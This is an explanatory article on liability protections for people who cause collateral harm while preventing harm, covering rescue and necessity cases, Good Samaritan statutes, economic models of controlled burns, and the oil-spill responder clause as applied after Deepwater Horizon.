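# Liability protections for safety interventions that cause collateral harm

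## What does ordinary law do when a protective act harms someone else?

Liability protections for safety interventions are legal rules that spare people and organisations some or all of the cost of a lawsuit when a step they took to prevent harm injures somebody else. Such a step, called a protective act, may be hurried, like dragging a stranger out of a wrecked car, or planned for months, like lighting a controlled fire to clear brush before the dry season. The person or organisation that takes it is the intervener, and any injury, loss or pollution that the act itself causes to someone else is collateral harm. Legislatures have long protected volunteers who give first aid and rescue crews. A newer question is whether to protect AI developers too, for instance when a company withdraws an unsafe model and this harms people who relied on it. Understanding what these protections change requires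 knowing how the law works without them.

Early on the morning after Halloween 2004, a car in Los Angeles County hit a kerb and a light pole at about 45 miles per hour. Lisa Torti, who was riding in another car, got out and pulled her friend Alexandra Van Horn from the front passenger seat. Torti later testified that she had seen smoke and liquid coming from the wreck and feared that it would catch fire or explode. Other witnesses remembered no smoke, and Van Horn testified that Torti had yanked her out "like a rag doll". Van Horn, who was permanently paralysed, sued Torti, alleging that the crash had injured only her vertebrae and that Torti had damaged her spinal cord by pulling her out. Torti relied on a state statute that shielded anyone who gave "emergency care at the scene of an emergency". In the California Supreme Court's *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), four justices read "care" as medical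 care, which Torti did not claim to have given. The statute therefore did not protect her, and whether she had been careless remained to be decided under the ordinary rules.

### Three standards of fault

These cases fall mostly under tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. If a crew cuts down a storm-damaged tree before it can fall on a road, and the trunk crushes a neighbour's parked car, how much the crew's carefulness matters depends on the standard the court applies.

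- Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. The crew pays for the car even if it did everything right. Courts reserve this for a few activities, with blasting as the textbook example.
- Negligence, also called simple negligence, is failure to take reasonable care. The crew pays if, say, nobody checked which way the trunk was leaning.
- Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, close to reckless disregard for others. The crew drops the tree across a busy pavement without looking to see whether anyone is on it.

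Negligence is the default standard, and it requires only ordinary prudence. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a case about a ship caught in a storm, the Minnesota Supreme Court wrote that the people in charge "were not required to use the highest human intelligence" or to try every possible experiment.

### Bystanders and rescuers

If Torti had stayed in her seat, Van Horn would almost certainly have had no claim against her. The common law, the judge-made law that England passed on to the United States and many other countries, separates misfeasance (doing harm) from nonfeasance (failing to prevent it). Abraham and Kendrick (2023) quote the scholar Francis Bohlen, who wrote in 1908 that no distinction was "more deeply rooted in the common law". The distinction can have ugly results. Montana (2018), in *Watch or Report?*, describes how five Florida teenagers filmed and taunted a disabled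 man as he drowned in a pond in 2017. They neither helped him nor called anyone, and Montana concludes that they were not liable. The same general rule applies in Hong Kong, according to CLIC's *Rescuers*, a page of legal information for the public.

The rule has exceptions. A casebook chapter, CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, reproduces an opinion that bases a duty on a party's own conduct, a service the party volunteers, or a special relationship with the person at risk. Innkeepers, for instance, owe such duties to their guests. A few American states also require bystanders by statute to help or call for help.

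The relevant exception for a volunteer rescuer is voluntary service. Once a person chooses to help, courts require reasonable care, even if the help is free. The majority in *Van Horn* traced this rule to section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under that section, as quoted in an opinion in the O'Connor Institute library, a careless volunteer can also owe damages for harm the other person suffered by relying on the help. A rescuer who starts to help and then gives up can therefore be in a worse legal position than one who never came.

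A stranger can therefore be sued for making a mistake while helping, but not for doing nothing. Whether this deters people from helping is a separate question, and the threat of a lawsuit may be smaller in practice than textbooks suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Good Samaritans get no aid from high court* reported that *Van Horn* was thought to be the first decision in which California's highest court let someone sue a person who had intervened in an accident in good faith.

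### What an emergency changes

Courts hold people who act in a sudden emergency to the standard of reasonable care, but compare them with a reasonable person facing the same danger. *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, requires the defendant to prove three things: that there was a sudden and unexpected emergency in which someone was in actual or apparent danger of immediate injury, that the defendant did not cause the emergency, and that the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would have in the same position, even if hindsight shows that another choice would have been safer.

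That last clause matters most, because it stops a jury from reasoning backwards from the injury. Under the notes to the instruction, a mistaken belief in danger can be enough if the danger was apparent, and danger to other people counts as well as danger to oneself. By Torti's account, she had a fair defence under this instruction even without a statute, because she saw what looked like a car about to burn, but by the other witnesses' account there was no apparent danger.

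The doctrine gives much less help to people who act in advance. The courts that the instruction cites limit it to physical danger so sudden that a person cannot use reasonable judgement. A land manager who plans a controlled burn in March for a fire season that starts in July has time to think, as does a company that schedules a safety shutdown, so both must meet the ordinary standard of care. The doctrine also does not protect defendants whose own negligence helped to create the emergency, which excludes many of the firms best placed to respond to an accident.

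### Necessity: when the damage is deliberate

Sometimes the intervener knowingly damages one person's property to save something else. Reasonable care is not a defense to a claim for deliberate damage, so courts turn to necessity, the doctrine that lets a person damage another's property to avert a greater harm. The best-known private necessity case is from Minnesota.

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm's winds reached fifty miles per hour. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced each line that parted or chafed, sometimes with a heavier one. Wind and waves repeatedly threw the hull against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded $500. On appeal, the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed with the shipowner that staying at the dock had been good judgement and prudent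 seamanship, but it upheld the $500 award.

The judges based this result on how the damage had happened. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or the lines had snapped without anyone's negligence, the owner would have owed nothing. But the crew had deliberately kept the ship at the dock, which saved her and damaged the dock. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can. It also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a dock owner's agent cast off a boat that had tied up without permission in bad weather. The Vermont court held the dock owner liable for the wreck. Together, the two decisions allow a ship to use a dock in a storm but require its owner to pay for damage caused by deliberately keeping it there.

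Justice Lewis dissented, and his objection has some force. The majority conceded that there would have been no liability if the crew had used the strongest cables from the start, so it is unclear why changing cables during the night should make a difference. He would have called the damage an inevitable accident, and a risk that a dock owner accepts on contracting with a ship. The majority's reply would have to be that the crew chose to replace the lines when they could plainly see the damage. An online case brief from Occidental College, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, gives an economic defence instead: neither side was at fault, somebody had to bear the loss, and the crew was better able than the dock owners to weigh the ship against the dock.

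Public necessity covers damage done to protect the community, and the owner may receive no compensation. On 24 December 1849, John Geary, the alcalde (chief magistrate) of San Francisco, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store with gunpowder to stop a spreading fire. The fire reached the site within minutes and burned past it. Surocco and his fellow plaintiffs had been carrying out their goods and could have saved more of them without the explosion. They claimed $65,000 and the trial court awarded them $7,500, but the California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

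The judges reasoned that a building about to spread a fire becomes a nuisance, which anyone may lawfully remove; otherwise one stubborn owner could ruin a whole city. They held that the constitutional right to compensation for property taken for public use did not apply, because Geary had acted for the benefit of individuals or the city and not for the state. The same rule covered the goods inside, since waiting for owners to empty a building would often make destroying it useless. But someone who destroys a house without "apparent or actual necessity" commits a trespass and must pay, and the necessity "must be clearly shown". It is not obvious from the opinion how those two phrases fit together when an intervener makes an honest mistake.

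### Why the dock owners collected and Surocco did not

The most natural explanation for why the shipowner had to pay and Geary did not is who gained. The shipowner damaged somebody else's dock to save its own ship, so the $500 award puts the cost on the party that benefited. Having to pay doesn't lead to worse decisions either, because a captain will still keep the ship tied up whenever he expects to save more than the dock damage will cost him. Geary was saving other people's houses. A $7,500 judgment against him personally would have put the whole cost of a city's rescue on one man and given him good reason to stand back.

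It also matters whether the property would have been destroyed anyway. The dock would have survived if the *Reynolds* had drifted off, whereas Surocco's house was going to burn whatever Geary did. But this cannot be the full explanation. In the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), which arose from the same fire, referees found that the flames would not inevitably have destroyed the house that the alcalde blew up. A year later, in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*, the same court cited *Dunbar* as having decided that the city was not liable, and refused payment for another building demolished on the mayor's orders.

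The difference is partly a disagreement between the courts. The Minnesota judges remarked in passing that when public necessity requires taking private property, the owner must be compensated. The California judges left compensation to the legislature and hoped it would act. Geary's own lawyers had suggested a compromise in which the people whose houses survived would contribute. They borrowed the idea from general average, the maritime rule that everyone with property aboard shares the loss when cargo is thrown over the side to save the ship. Their suggestion separates the question of whether the intervener should pay from the question of whether the injured person should be compensated, which *Surocco* had treated as one. Owners still bring the second question to court when public authorities destroy their property in an emergency.

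### Safe harbours

A legislature that finds these results too harsh on those who intervene can create a safe harbour, a rule that removes or reduces legal liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. The table below lists the forms roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies each form to the tree crew, assuming that the crew was careless, but not grossly so, and met the rule's other conditions.

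| Form | What it does | What the car's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of due care | The court assumes that the intervener took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise | Full damages, if her evidence is good enough |
| Affirmative defence | The intervener escapes liability by raising and proving the facts that the rule lists | Nothing if the crew proves them, full damages if it cannot |
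| Gross-negligence standard | Simple negligence no longer creates liability | Nothing |
| Damages cap | Liability stands, up to a fixed sum | Damages up to the cap |
| Indemnity | Someone else, often a government, pays what the intervener owes | Full damages, from another purse |
| Full immunity | The claim fails even if the intervener was careless | Nothing |

The order is rough because it ranks the forms by how well they protect the intervener. The car's owner would rank them differently, since indemnity, near the bottom of the table, pays her in full, while the gross-negligence standard above it leaves her with nothing. A presumption may change little in an ordinary negligence suit, where the injured person has to prove carelessness anyway. With an affirmative defence, the intervener has to prove that the defence applies. The sudden-emergency doctrine already works this way in California,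 where an appeals court called it an affirmative defence in *Linda Babski v. Rocky Lowell* (Lawzilla).

Everyday usage blurs these categories. Montana finds that every American state has a Good Samaritan law, a statute protecting people who help in an emergency, but that the "immunity" in these laws almost never covers grossly negligent help, so most of them are gross-negligence standards. The statute that Torti invoked was rarer because it gave full immunity to unpaid helpers who acted in good faith. Justice Baxter, who disagreed with the majority's reading of it, contrasted it with the rule for trained rescue crews, who lost their protection if they were grossly negligent. He thought that stricter rule suited their training and pay. He found the majority's distinction between medical and other help illogical, under which a passer-by who pulled someone from a burning building could be sued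 for injuries caused on the way out but would be immune for botching the resuscitation afterward.

The California legislature responded in 2009 with *CA AB83*, an urgency measure that took effect at once. It extended the protection to nonmedical help, so it now covered rescuers like Torti. It also replaced full immunity for ordinary members of the public with a gross-negligence standard, so first-aiders who were grossly careless were no longer protected. The dispute over whether there was smoke would still matter under the amended text, because a jury could hardly judge how careless Torti had been without deciding what she saw.

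## Why might liability discourage protective acts that are worth taking?

Lisa Torti exposed herself to a lawsuit by pulling her friend out of a wrecked car. If the car had burned a minute later, nobody would have owed her anything for saving her friend's life. Most people who intervene face this imbalance, because the law can hold them liable for harm they cause but rarely makes anyone compensate them for harm they prevent. Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, treats this as a puzzle, because people who bore all the harms and collected all the benefits of their actions would have good reason to do whatever is worth doing and nothing else.

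Rescue is one exception. According to Porat, someone who saves another person's property in an emergency, with no chance to ask first, can recover a reasonable charge, but someone who saves a life can recover only for professional services. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), an Arkansas court let a doctor collect for emergency surgery on an unconscious stranger. A surgeon could therefore have billed Van Horn, but Torti could not. At sea, salvors have long earned awards for saving ships and cargo. Landes and Posner (1978) studied them alongside unpaid rescuers in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, an early economic treatment of law and altruism. The rescue exception gives little help to people who act months ahead of a danger, since they have time to ask for payment and the beneficiaries have time to refuse.

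### A burn that is worth 60

Suppose a landowner hires a contractor to burn off brush before the fire season. The figures here are invented and in thousands of dollars. The landowner pays a fee of 20, and the burn costs the contractor 10. It reduces the district's expected wildfire damage (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) by 100. There is also a 3 per cent chance that the burn escapes and does 1,000 of damage to the neighbours, an expected harm of 30. The fee only moves money from the landowner to the contractor, so the burn is worth 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 to society.

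Under strict liability, the contractor earns 20, spends 10 and expects to pay 30 in damages. It would lose 20 on average, so it turns the job down and society forgoes the 60. Under a negligence rule, if courts never make mistakes, a careful contractor pays no damages, so it lights the fire and keeps 10.

The burn would also go ahead under strict liability if the landowner paid a fee above 40, but the landowner may not be willing to, because much of the benefit of 100 goes to other people. Neighbours who expect the burn to happen anyway have little reason to contribute. Porat gives a similar example of a building that costs 15 and brings 10 to its owner and 10 to the neighbours. It is worth building, but the owner won't build it unless the neighbours contribute at least 5, and each of them would rather wait for the others to pay.

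Now suppose that after an escape, courts wrongly blame a careful contractor with probability p. Expected damages are then 30p and the contractor's expected gain is 10 − 30p, so it takes the job only if p is below one third. If defending lawsuits also costs it 4 on average, whether it wins or loses, the threshold drops to one fifth. The contractor is this sensitive to court errors because it keeps only 10 of the value the burn creates but is exposed to the whole 30 in damages.

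These averages probably understate the deterrent for a small business. With p at one tenth, the expected cost of wrongful verdicts is only 3, but the contractor has a 0.3 per cent chance of owing 1,000. Some people would refuse that risk at any ordinary fee unless an insurer took it on. A contractor with only 100 in assets, however, can't lose more than 100, so it accepts the job even under strict liability, which costs it about 3 on average. Strict liability may therefore shift the work from firms that could compensate the neighbours to firms that couldn't.

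### What immunity costs

Immunity solves the contractor's problem because the contractor keeps 10 however a court would have judged its work. But immunity can create another problem when there is a safer way to do the job. Suppose an extra crew and a water truck would cost another 5 and cut the chance of an escape from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, reducing the expected harm from 30 to 10. Spending 5 to avoid 20 of harm would raise the value of the burn from 60 to 75.

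Negligence law gives the contractor a reason to hire the crew. The best-known test for negligence is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* defines a defendant as negligent under this formula if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Here the burden is 5 and the precaution prevents 20 of expected harm, so leaving out the crew is negligent. The contractor keeps 5 if it hires the crew and can expect to lose 20 if it doesn't.

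An immune contractor keeps 5 if it hires the crew and 10 if it doesn't, so it skips the crew. This is moral hazard, taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Negligence law guards against it fairly well even when courts miss many cases of carelessness, because skipping the crew leaves a contractor better off only if it pays for fewer than one in six of the escapes it causes.

Immunity can also lead to burns that should not happen. Suppose that at another site the wildfire danger is slight, and a burn would prevent only 20 of damage, all of it to the client's own barns. The burn still costs 10 and has an expected harm of 30, so it makes society 20 worse off. But the client will pay up to 20 for it, so an immune contractor can earn up to 10 by going ahead, while the neighbours bear the risk.

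Economists distinguish between the level of care, or how carefully people do something each time, and the level of activity, or how often they do it. The missing crew is a failure of care, and the pointless burn is a failure of activity. Negligence law handles failures of care much better than failures of activity. A court could in principle find it unreasonable to light the second fire at all, but Hylton (2006) observes in *Liability Externalities and the Law* that negligence claims usually concern discrete precautions, such as looking both ways before crossing a road, and seldom concern general choices, such as whether to travel by boat or by plane. A contractor that burned a pointless site very carefully might well escape liability even without immunity.

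The people who benefit from a protective act can also be careless about its side effects. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, imagine a heart-attack patient who can take an ambulance for $100 or accept a free lift from a passing driver. The ambulance poses no risk to pedestrians, but the driver imposes $200 of expected harm on them. If the patient won't be liable for the pedestrians' injuries, the free lift looks better. The landowner with the barns is in the same position.

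### Yoder's model

Yoder (2005), in *Liability, regulation and endogenous risk*, built a formal model of these two effects for controlled burning. In the model, a landowner's expected gain from a burn is

v = b − ρ·d(x, z) − w·x

where b is the benefit of the burn to that landowner, x is the amount of precaution, w is the cost of each unit of precaution, and d is the expected damage from an escape, which depends on precaution and on local conditions z. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for how strict the state's liability law is. Yoder's version also multiplies the damage by a random term that averages one, which makes no difference to the expected gain.

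The landowner adds precaution until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected liability. A higher ρ increases care because each unit of precaution then saves more. It also reduces activity because every burn becomes less profitable, even after the landowner adjusts, and landowners for whom burning was barely worthwhile stop.

Yoder ranks gross negligence as the least strict rule, followed by simple negligence and then strict liability. The ranking assumes that courts make no mistakes, and he admits that a single index is a simplification. Under a well-set negligence rule, landowners take just enough care to meet the standard and pay no damages, so a stricter standard costs them only the extra precaution. He argues that strict liability creates moral hazard among neighbours, who have little reason to protect their own property if they know they will be compensated.

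The model predicts that under stricter liability fewer burns escape and each escape does less damage. It also predicts that, other things equal, states with a gross-negligence rule have more and worse escapes. Yoder then tested these predictions against American fire records.

The total in these predictions covers only damage from escaped burns. It excludes the wildfires that an abandoned burn would have prevented, which affect the landowner's decision only as far as the landowner's own benefit b reflects them. In the contractor's case, strict liability cuts the expected damage from escapes from 30 to zero, but 100 of wildfire damage follows. The model explains well how landowners respond to liability, but deciding how strict liability should be also requires a separate estimate of what the burns are worth to everyone else.

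### Crediting the intervener for the benefit

The law could give interveners some credit for the good they do instead of removing their liability. Porat (2007), in *Offsetting risks*, describes a doctor who must choose between two equally useful treatments. Treatment A has a 10 per cent chance of doing 5,000 of harm to the patient's left arm, and treatment B has a 10 per cent chance of doing 4,000 of harm to the right arm. The doctor negligently picks A and the harm occurs. Courts would award 5,000, so the doctor faced an expected liability of 500 for a choice that made the patient only 100 worse off on average. Porat would award 1,000, so that the expected liability matches the extra risk. He blames the present rule for some defensive medicine, the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

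Porat and Posner extend the idea to benefits for third parties. Suppose a driver rushing a sick passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian, and the pedestrian loses 100 while the passenger gains 80. Society's net loss is 20, but the driver owes 100. The law could let the driver pay only 20, or make the driver pay 100 and recover 80 from the passenger. The second option fully compensates the pedestrian. If the benefit exceeds the harm, as with the contractor's burn, by the same logic the intervener should end up paying nothing.

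Their article also contains the best argument against doing this. Suppose the driver can choose between a route full of pedestrians, with an expected harm of 50, and an equally fast route with no pedestrians. If the driver can set the passenger's 80 against any damages, the driver pays nothing on either route and has no reason to take the safe one. Once the 100 of prevented wildfire damage cancels the contractor's liability, the contractor likewise has no reason to spend 5 on the extra crew. A generous offset therefore has the same flaw as immunity. The problem goes away if interveners can charge the people they help, because damages then come out of their earnings, as they do for any other business.

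It is also hard to know whether the benefit was real. If an ambulance would have reached the passenger just as quickly, the driver's dash had no benefit. If the fire service would have contained the wildfire anyway, the burn prevented much less than 100. Porat and Posner conclude that courts are generally right to be wary of offsets, but would allow more than courts do now.

Porat's 2009 proposal would keep liability for harm and require beneficiaries to pay. The duty would apply only where the market, the government and private agreement all fail to provide the benefit, where courts are unlikely to overvalue it, and where enforcement costs little enough. Recipients would typically owe the smaller of their undisputed benefit and their share of the reasonable cost. If that cost included expected damages (an extension that Porat does not spell out), the people protected by the burn would owe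 up to 40 between them, and the contractor could compensate the neighbours without losing money. An obvious objection is that people would have to pay for something they never ordered. Porat argues that the law has not imposed such a duty because victims and beneficiaries pose different problems. If everyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, many useful activities would stop, so the law lets them proceed and makes injurers pay afterwards. That problem does not arise with beneficiaries, who have no such veto.

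### Does negligence law already count the benefits?

The main objection to safe harbours is that a properly run negligence system already does what they are meant to do. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a New Hampshire case that Porat and Posner cite, a loud noise from a telephone company's equipment injured a customer during a call. The court found no negligence because the noise resulted from precautions that reduced the risk of electrocuting bystanders. Hylton likewise thinks that the common law already takes most outside benefits into account, applying negligence where an activity's benefits and harms to others are roughly in balance and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits. If so, only judicial mistakes, legal costs and uncertainty could justify a safe harbour.

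The objection holds for the contractor's burn. Without errors, negligence gives the right answer, and the only effect of immunity is to lose the crew. But the objection assumes that negligence applies. Yoder counted four American states (Connecticut, New Hampshire, North Dakota and Oklahoma) that held burners strictly liable, so courts there had no reason to weigh a burn's benefits. Those states could fix this by adopting negligence, without any special protection.

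The remaining reasons, mistakes and costs, also matter more than the objection suggests, because the court considers the benefits only when deciding whether the defendant was negligent. If it finds negligence, the defendant owes the whole loss. Hylton agrees that this jump in liability can lead to excessive care. To improve the courts, he would have them analyse causation more carefully, so that defendants pay only for the harm their carelessness added, and take advice from neutral experts in medical cases. This would help, but the contractor would still have to pay for its defence and could not be sure of the verdict before lighting the fire.

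Some worthwhile acts would not be taken under any liability rule. Hylton discusses a condition proposed by Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, under which an actor's fee minus expected damages should equal the benefit to others minus the expected harm to them. For the burn, the net benefit to others is 70 and the fee is 20, so damages would have to be minus 50, meaning somebody would have to pay the contractor 50 more. If the burn cost 40 instead of 10, it would still be worth 30 to society, but a contractor with a fee of 20 would decline it even with full immunity. Hylton doubts that medicine creates large benefits that fees fail to reflect, since most patients know that treatment is worth more to them than it costs. That reasoning applies much less to a burn that protects a whole district.

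Some scholars reject the economic framing altogether. Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, a reply to a related article by Porat, argues that tort law contains its own account of what liability should match, and that Porat's examples pose no problem under that account. Porat concedes that corrective justice, the principle that a wrongdoer should repair the wrong, supports full damages. But that principle gives little support to wrongful verdicts against careful interveners, so it doesn't remove the case for protecting them.

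The table shows how the contractor fares under each rule once the extra crew is available. The third row assumes that courts blame careful contractors after 60 per cent of escapes. The last row describes a safe harbour that protects only contractors who hire the crew and leaves the others subject to negligence law.

| Rule | Contractor's gain without the crew | Contractor's gain with the crew | What the contractor does | Value to society |
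|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −20 | −5 | Declines | 0 |
| Negligence, no errors | −20 | 5 | Burns with the crew | 75 |
| Negligence, frequent errors | −20 | −1 | Declines | 0 |
| Full immunity | 10 | 5 | Burns without the crew | 60 |
| Safe harbour requiring the crew | −20 | 5 | Burns with the crew | 75 |

Full immunity beats a negligence rule here only if courts wrongly blame careful contractors more than half the time, or somewhat less often once legal costs are included. Courts seem unlikely to be wrong that often. But contractors act on the error rate they fear, and someone who has never been to court may expect a very high one. If that is the main problem, better information about how cases turn out might be a cheaper solution than a new statute.

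A safe harbour that spells out the required precautions does as well as error-free negligence in this example, and the contractor can check before lighting the fire whether it qualifies. Requiring precautions would not stop the pointless burn beside the barns, though, because even with the crew that burn still costs society 5 and earns the protected contractor 5. To prevent it, protection would also have to depend on whether the burn was needed, for instance by requiring a permit.

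## How is a safe harbour written, and how did one fare in court?

American law has a safe harbour that depends on official approval. It protects people who respond to oil spills if they follow a government plan or a government official's directions. Congress added it to the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It is now paragraph (c)(4) of *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, section 1321 of title 33 of the U.S. Code.

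The legislators had the burn contractor's problem in mind when they warned that the "substantial financial risks and liability exposures" of spill work could deter contractors from responding promptly. The warning appears in their conference report, the joint explanation that negotiators from both houses issue with a final bill. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana cited the report in *Order & Reasons* (2012), one of several rulings in which he decided how much protection responders had after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

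### The clause, part by part

Two other statutes make useful comparisons. Tennessee's responder statute, which appears in PocketLaw's *Exemption From Liability for Cleanups Related to National Contingency Plan*, copies much of the federal wording. Lisa Torti relied on California's Good Samaritan statute, which the table gives as amended in 2009.

| Part | Federal responder clause | Tennessee responder statute | California Good Samaritan statute |
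|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any person | Any person | Anyone acting in good faith and without pay |
| Which acts | Care, assistance or advice about a spill or a substantial threat of one | Care, assistance or advice | Medical or other help at the scene of an emergency |
| Official link | The National Contingency Plan or federal directions | The same, or directions from the state's spill official | None |
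| Conduct that forfeits protection | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Gross negligence or worse |
| Harm left out | Personal injury and death | Personal injury and death | None |
| Who owes instead | The responsible party | The responsible party | Nobody |

The federal clause covers any "person", so a highly paid contractor gets the same protection as a volunteer. California's limit to unpaid helpers suits roadside emergencies, where legislators want passers-by to stop. The same limit would make little sense offshore, because the people who own skimming vessels and spray planes do this work for a living.

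The protection covers failures to act as well as actions. It also covers advice, which matters because contractors recommend methods to the officials who choose between them. The conduct must relate to a discharge, which the U.S. Code defines broadly enough to include leaking, pumping and dumping, or to a "substantial threat" of one. A salvage firm that pumps fuel out of a grounded ship can therefore qualify even though nothing has leaked and it had days to plan, whereas the sudden-emergency doctrine would hardly help it. But it is unclear whether a chemical company that sells a product to the responders and never goes near the water is giving "assistance", much as the meaning of "care" was unclear in Torti's case.

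This clause differs from a Good Samaritan law mainly in its link to official plans and orders. The act must be "consistent with the National Contingency Plan", the federal government's standing rulebook for oil spills and toxic releases, or must follow the President's directions. In practice a Federal On-Scene Coordinator exercises the President's powers, and in coastal waters that is a Coast Guard officer. If a spill is big enough to threaten public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response, and every private firm taking part must comply. A public official therefore decides whether an act is worth doing, whereas no official made that decision about the pointless burn beside the barns. The clause does not protect a responder who improvises outside the plan and without orders, however sensible the improvisation.

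The clause does not protect a responsible party, the person whom the law holds responsible for the original danger, such as the owner of the leaking well. It also excludes clean-ups under the federal hazardous-waste law of 1980. Like most Good Samaritan laws, it does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The remaining exclusion, for personal injury and wrongful death, is odd compared with Good Samaritan laws, which mainly protect helpers from liability for injury. In California, a careless first-aider is not liable for making an injury worse, but the federal clause does not protect a careless spill responder who hurts someone. The passages of the conference report that Barbier quoted do not explain the exclusion. One plausible reason is that a spill can cause economic losses large enough to bankrupt any contractor, while injuries to workers look more like an ordinary cost of business.

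Lastly, the clause makes the responsible party liable for any removal costs and damages from which it exempts others. Suppose a crew sets floating boom on the coordinator's orders and carelessly lets it scrape across an oyster bed, and a snapped line breaks a deckhand's arm. The oyster grower can collect from the responsible party, but can sue the crew only if it was grossly negligent. The deckhand can sue the crew for ordinary negligence. For property damage, then, the clause combines a gross-negligence standard with something close to indemnity.

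Marine Link's *Responder Immunity* (2022), a commentary in the maritime trade press, reported no known case of liability under the provision. But it noted that plaintiffs have repeatedly sued responders anyway, alleging personal injury and gross negligence, and that responders must then pay lawyers to answer them. The commentary argues for broader immunity, and its count presumably misses private settlements. If it is roughly right, though, responders' main legal expense has been defending themselves, and for the burn contractor that expense was enough to cut the tolerable error rate from one third to one fifth.

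### 1.8 million gallons of dispersant

On 20 April 2010 a blowout and fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about fifty miles off Louisiana, killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the broken well into the Gulf of Mexico until engineers capped it on 15 July. BP, which owned most of the well, was the responsible party.

Responders skimmed the oil, burned it, fenced it off with boom and treated it with dispersants, chemicals that break up a slick so that the oil mixes into the water. Dispersing the oil keeps some of it away from marshes and surface wildlife, and microbes may digest it faster. The responders used about 1.8 million gallons of two versions of Corexit, a dispersant made by Nalco, spraying some on the surface and releasing some under water near the leak.

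The coordinator authorised the first spraying on 21 April, after judging that dispersants would probably do the environment more good than harm, and approved their use daily until 19 July, with limits on place and quantity. Both versions of Corexit had been on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) list of spill products for years, one since 1978 and the other since 1994. The regulations prescribe a disclaimer saying that a listing is not an approval. The manufacturer submits data, and a dispersant must pass a minimum test of effectiveness. Toxicity tests on a small fish and a shrimp were also required, but the agency set no limit on toxicity and left coordinators to weigh it.

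Clean-up crews, people who decontaminated boats, beach workers, coastal residents and holidaymakers sued defendants including BP, Nalco and the clean-up companies. They blamed oil, dispersant or both for headaches, nausea, breathing trouble, rashes, burns and lesions, and wanted money for medical monitoring in case other illnesses appeared later. Because these were claims for personal injury, the responder clause did not bar them.

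Nalco and the clean-up companies offered other defences. In 2011 Barbier called these plausible but wanted evidence, so he gave both sides a period to gather it. The committee of lawyers running the plaintiffs' case, which was then negotiating with BP, stopped pursuing evidence against the other defendants, calling this a "strategic decision". It tried to drop those claims while leaving individuals free to revive them, but Barbier refused to allow this. As a result, he ruled largely on facts that the defendants had agreed with the federal government and that no plaintiff's lawyer had tested.

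### Why the claims against Nalco failed

Nalco argued pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A federal statute can displace judge-made maritime law in a similar way. Laws can conflict because nobody could obey both at once, or because a state law would obstruct what Congress set out to achieve. Barbier found the second kind of conflict.

Barbier began with the chain of command. Before 1990 the government could take charge of a large spill but did not have to. Congress then required it to, because confusion about who was in charge had slowed earlier responses. The EPA later explained that a state could not impose stricter measures while the federal coordinator was directing the work. The federal plan also called for coordinators to consider dispersants and weigh their toxicity against their benefits. Barbier concluded that courts should not second-guess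 the choice of dispersant, just as states and private firms should not disobey it.

The plaintiffs replied that they were objecting to Corexit as a defective product, not to the coordinator's actions. They argued that scientific knowledge had advanced since the EPA listed it, and that Nalco could have changed the formula or stopped selling it. Barbier thought this made no difference, because pre-emption depends on a lawsuit's effect, not its purpose. At the next big spill, he wrote, "the threat of liability might cause the manufacturer of dispersant X to refuse" to supply it, even though the coordinator had decided to use it. Even hesitation by the manufacturer, he reasoned, would deprive responders of a tool that Congress had meant them to have.

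He cited two earlier cases in support, neither of which involved workers who said a product had made them ill. In one, the Supreme Court barred Vermont residents from suing a New York paper mill under Vermont law over waste that reached them, because suits under the law of every affected state would undermine a federal permit system. In the other, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian city's rules on contaminated land, partly on the ground that uncertain liability discourages clean-up.

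The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that Congress would not have excluded personal-injury claims from the responder clause if it had wanted judges to bar them anyway. Barbier responded in a footnote, comparing the responder clause to an express pre-emption clause, in which Congress specifies the state laws it is overriding. He noted that courts can find implied pre-emption beyond such a provision. He thought his ruling served the responder clause's purpose of encouraging a prompt response, and added that other injury claims might succeed if they posed no obstacle to the federal scheme.

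This is a defensible reading of the text. The exclusions provide only that the immunity in the clause "does not apply" to certain people and claims. They don't create a right to sue, and they leave a defendant free to find a defence elsewhere. The savings clauses, in which Congress preserved the states' power to impose liability for removal activities, gave the plaintiffs better support. Barbier answered that courts avoid reading such clauses so broadly that they upset the rest of the statute. He also read the most relevant ones as covering only spills that begin within a state, and this oil came from a well in federal waters. People hurt in the response to a burst tank on a river bank would therefore have a stronger argument than the Gulf workers did.

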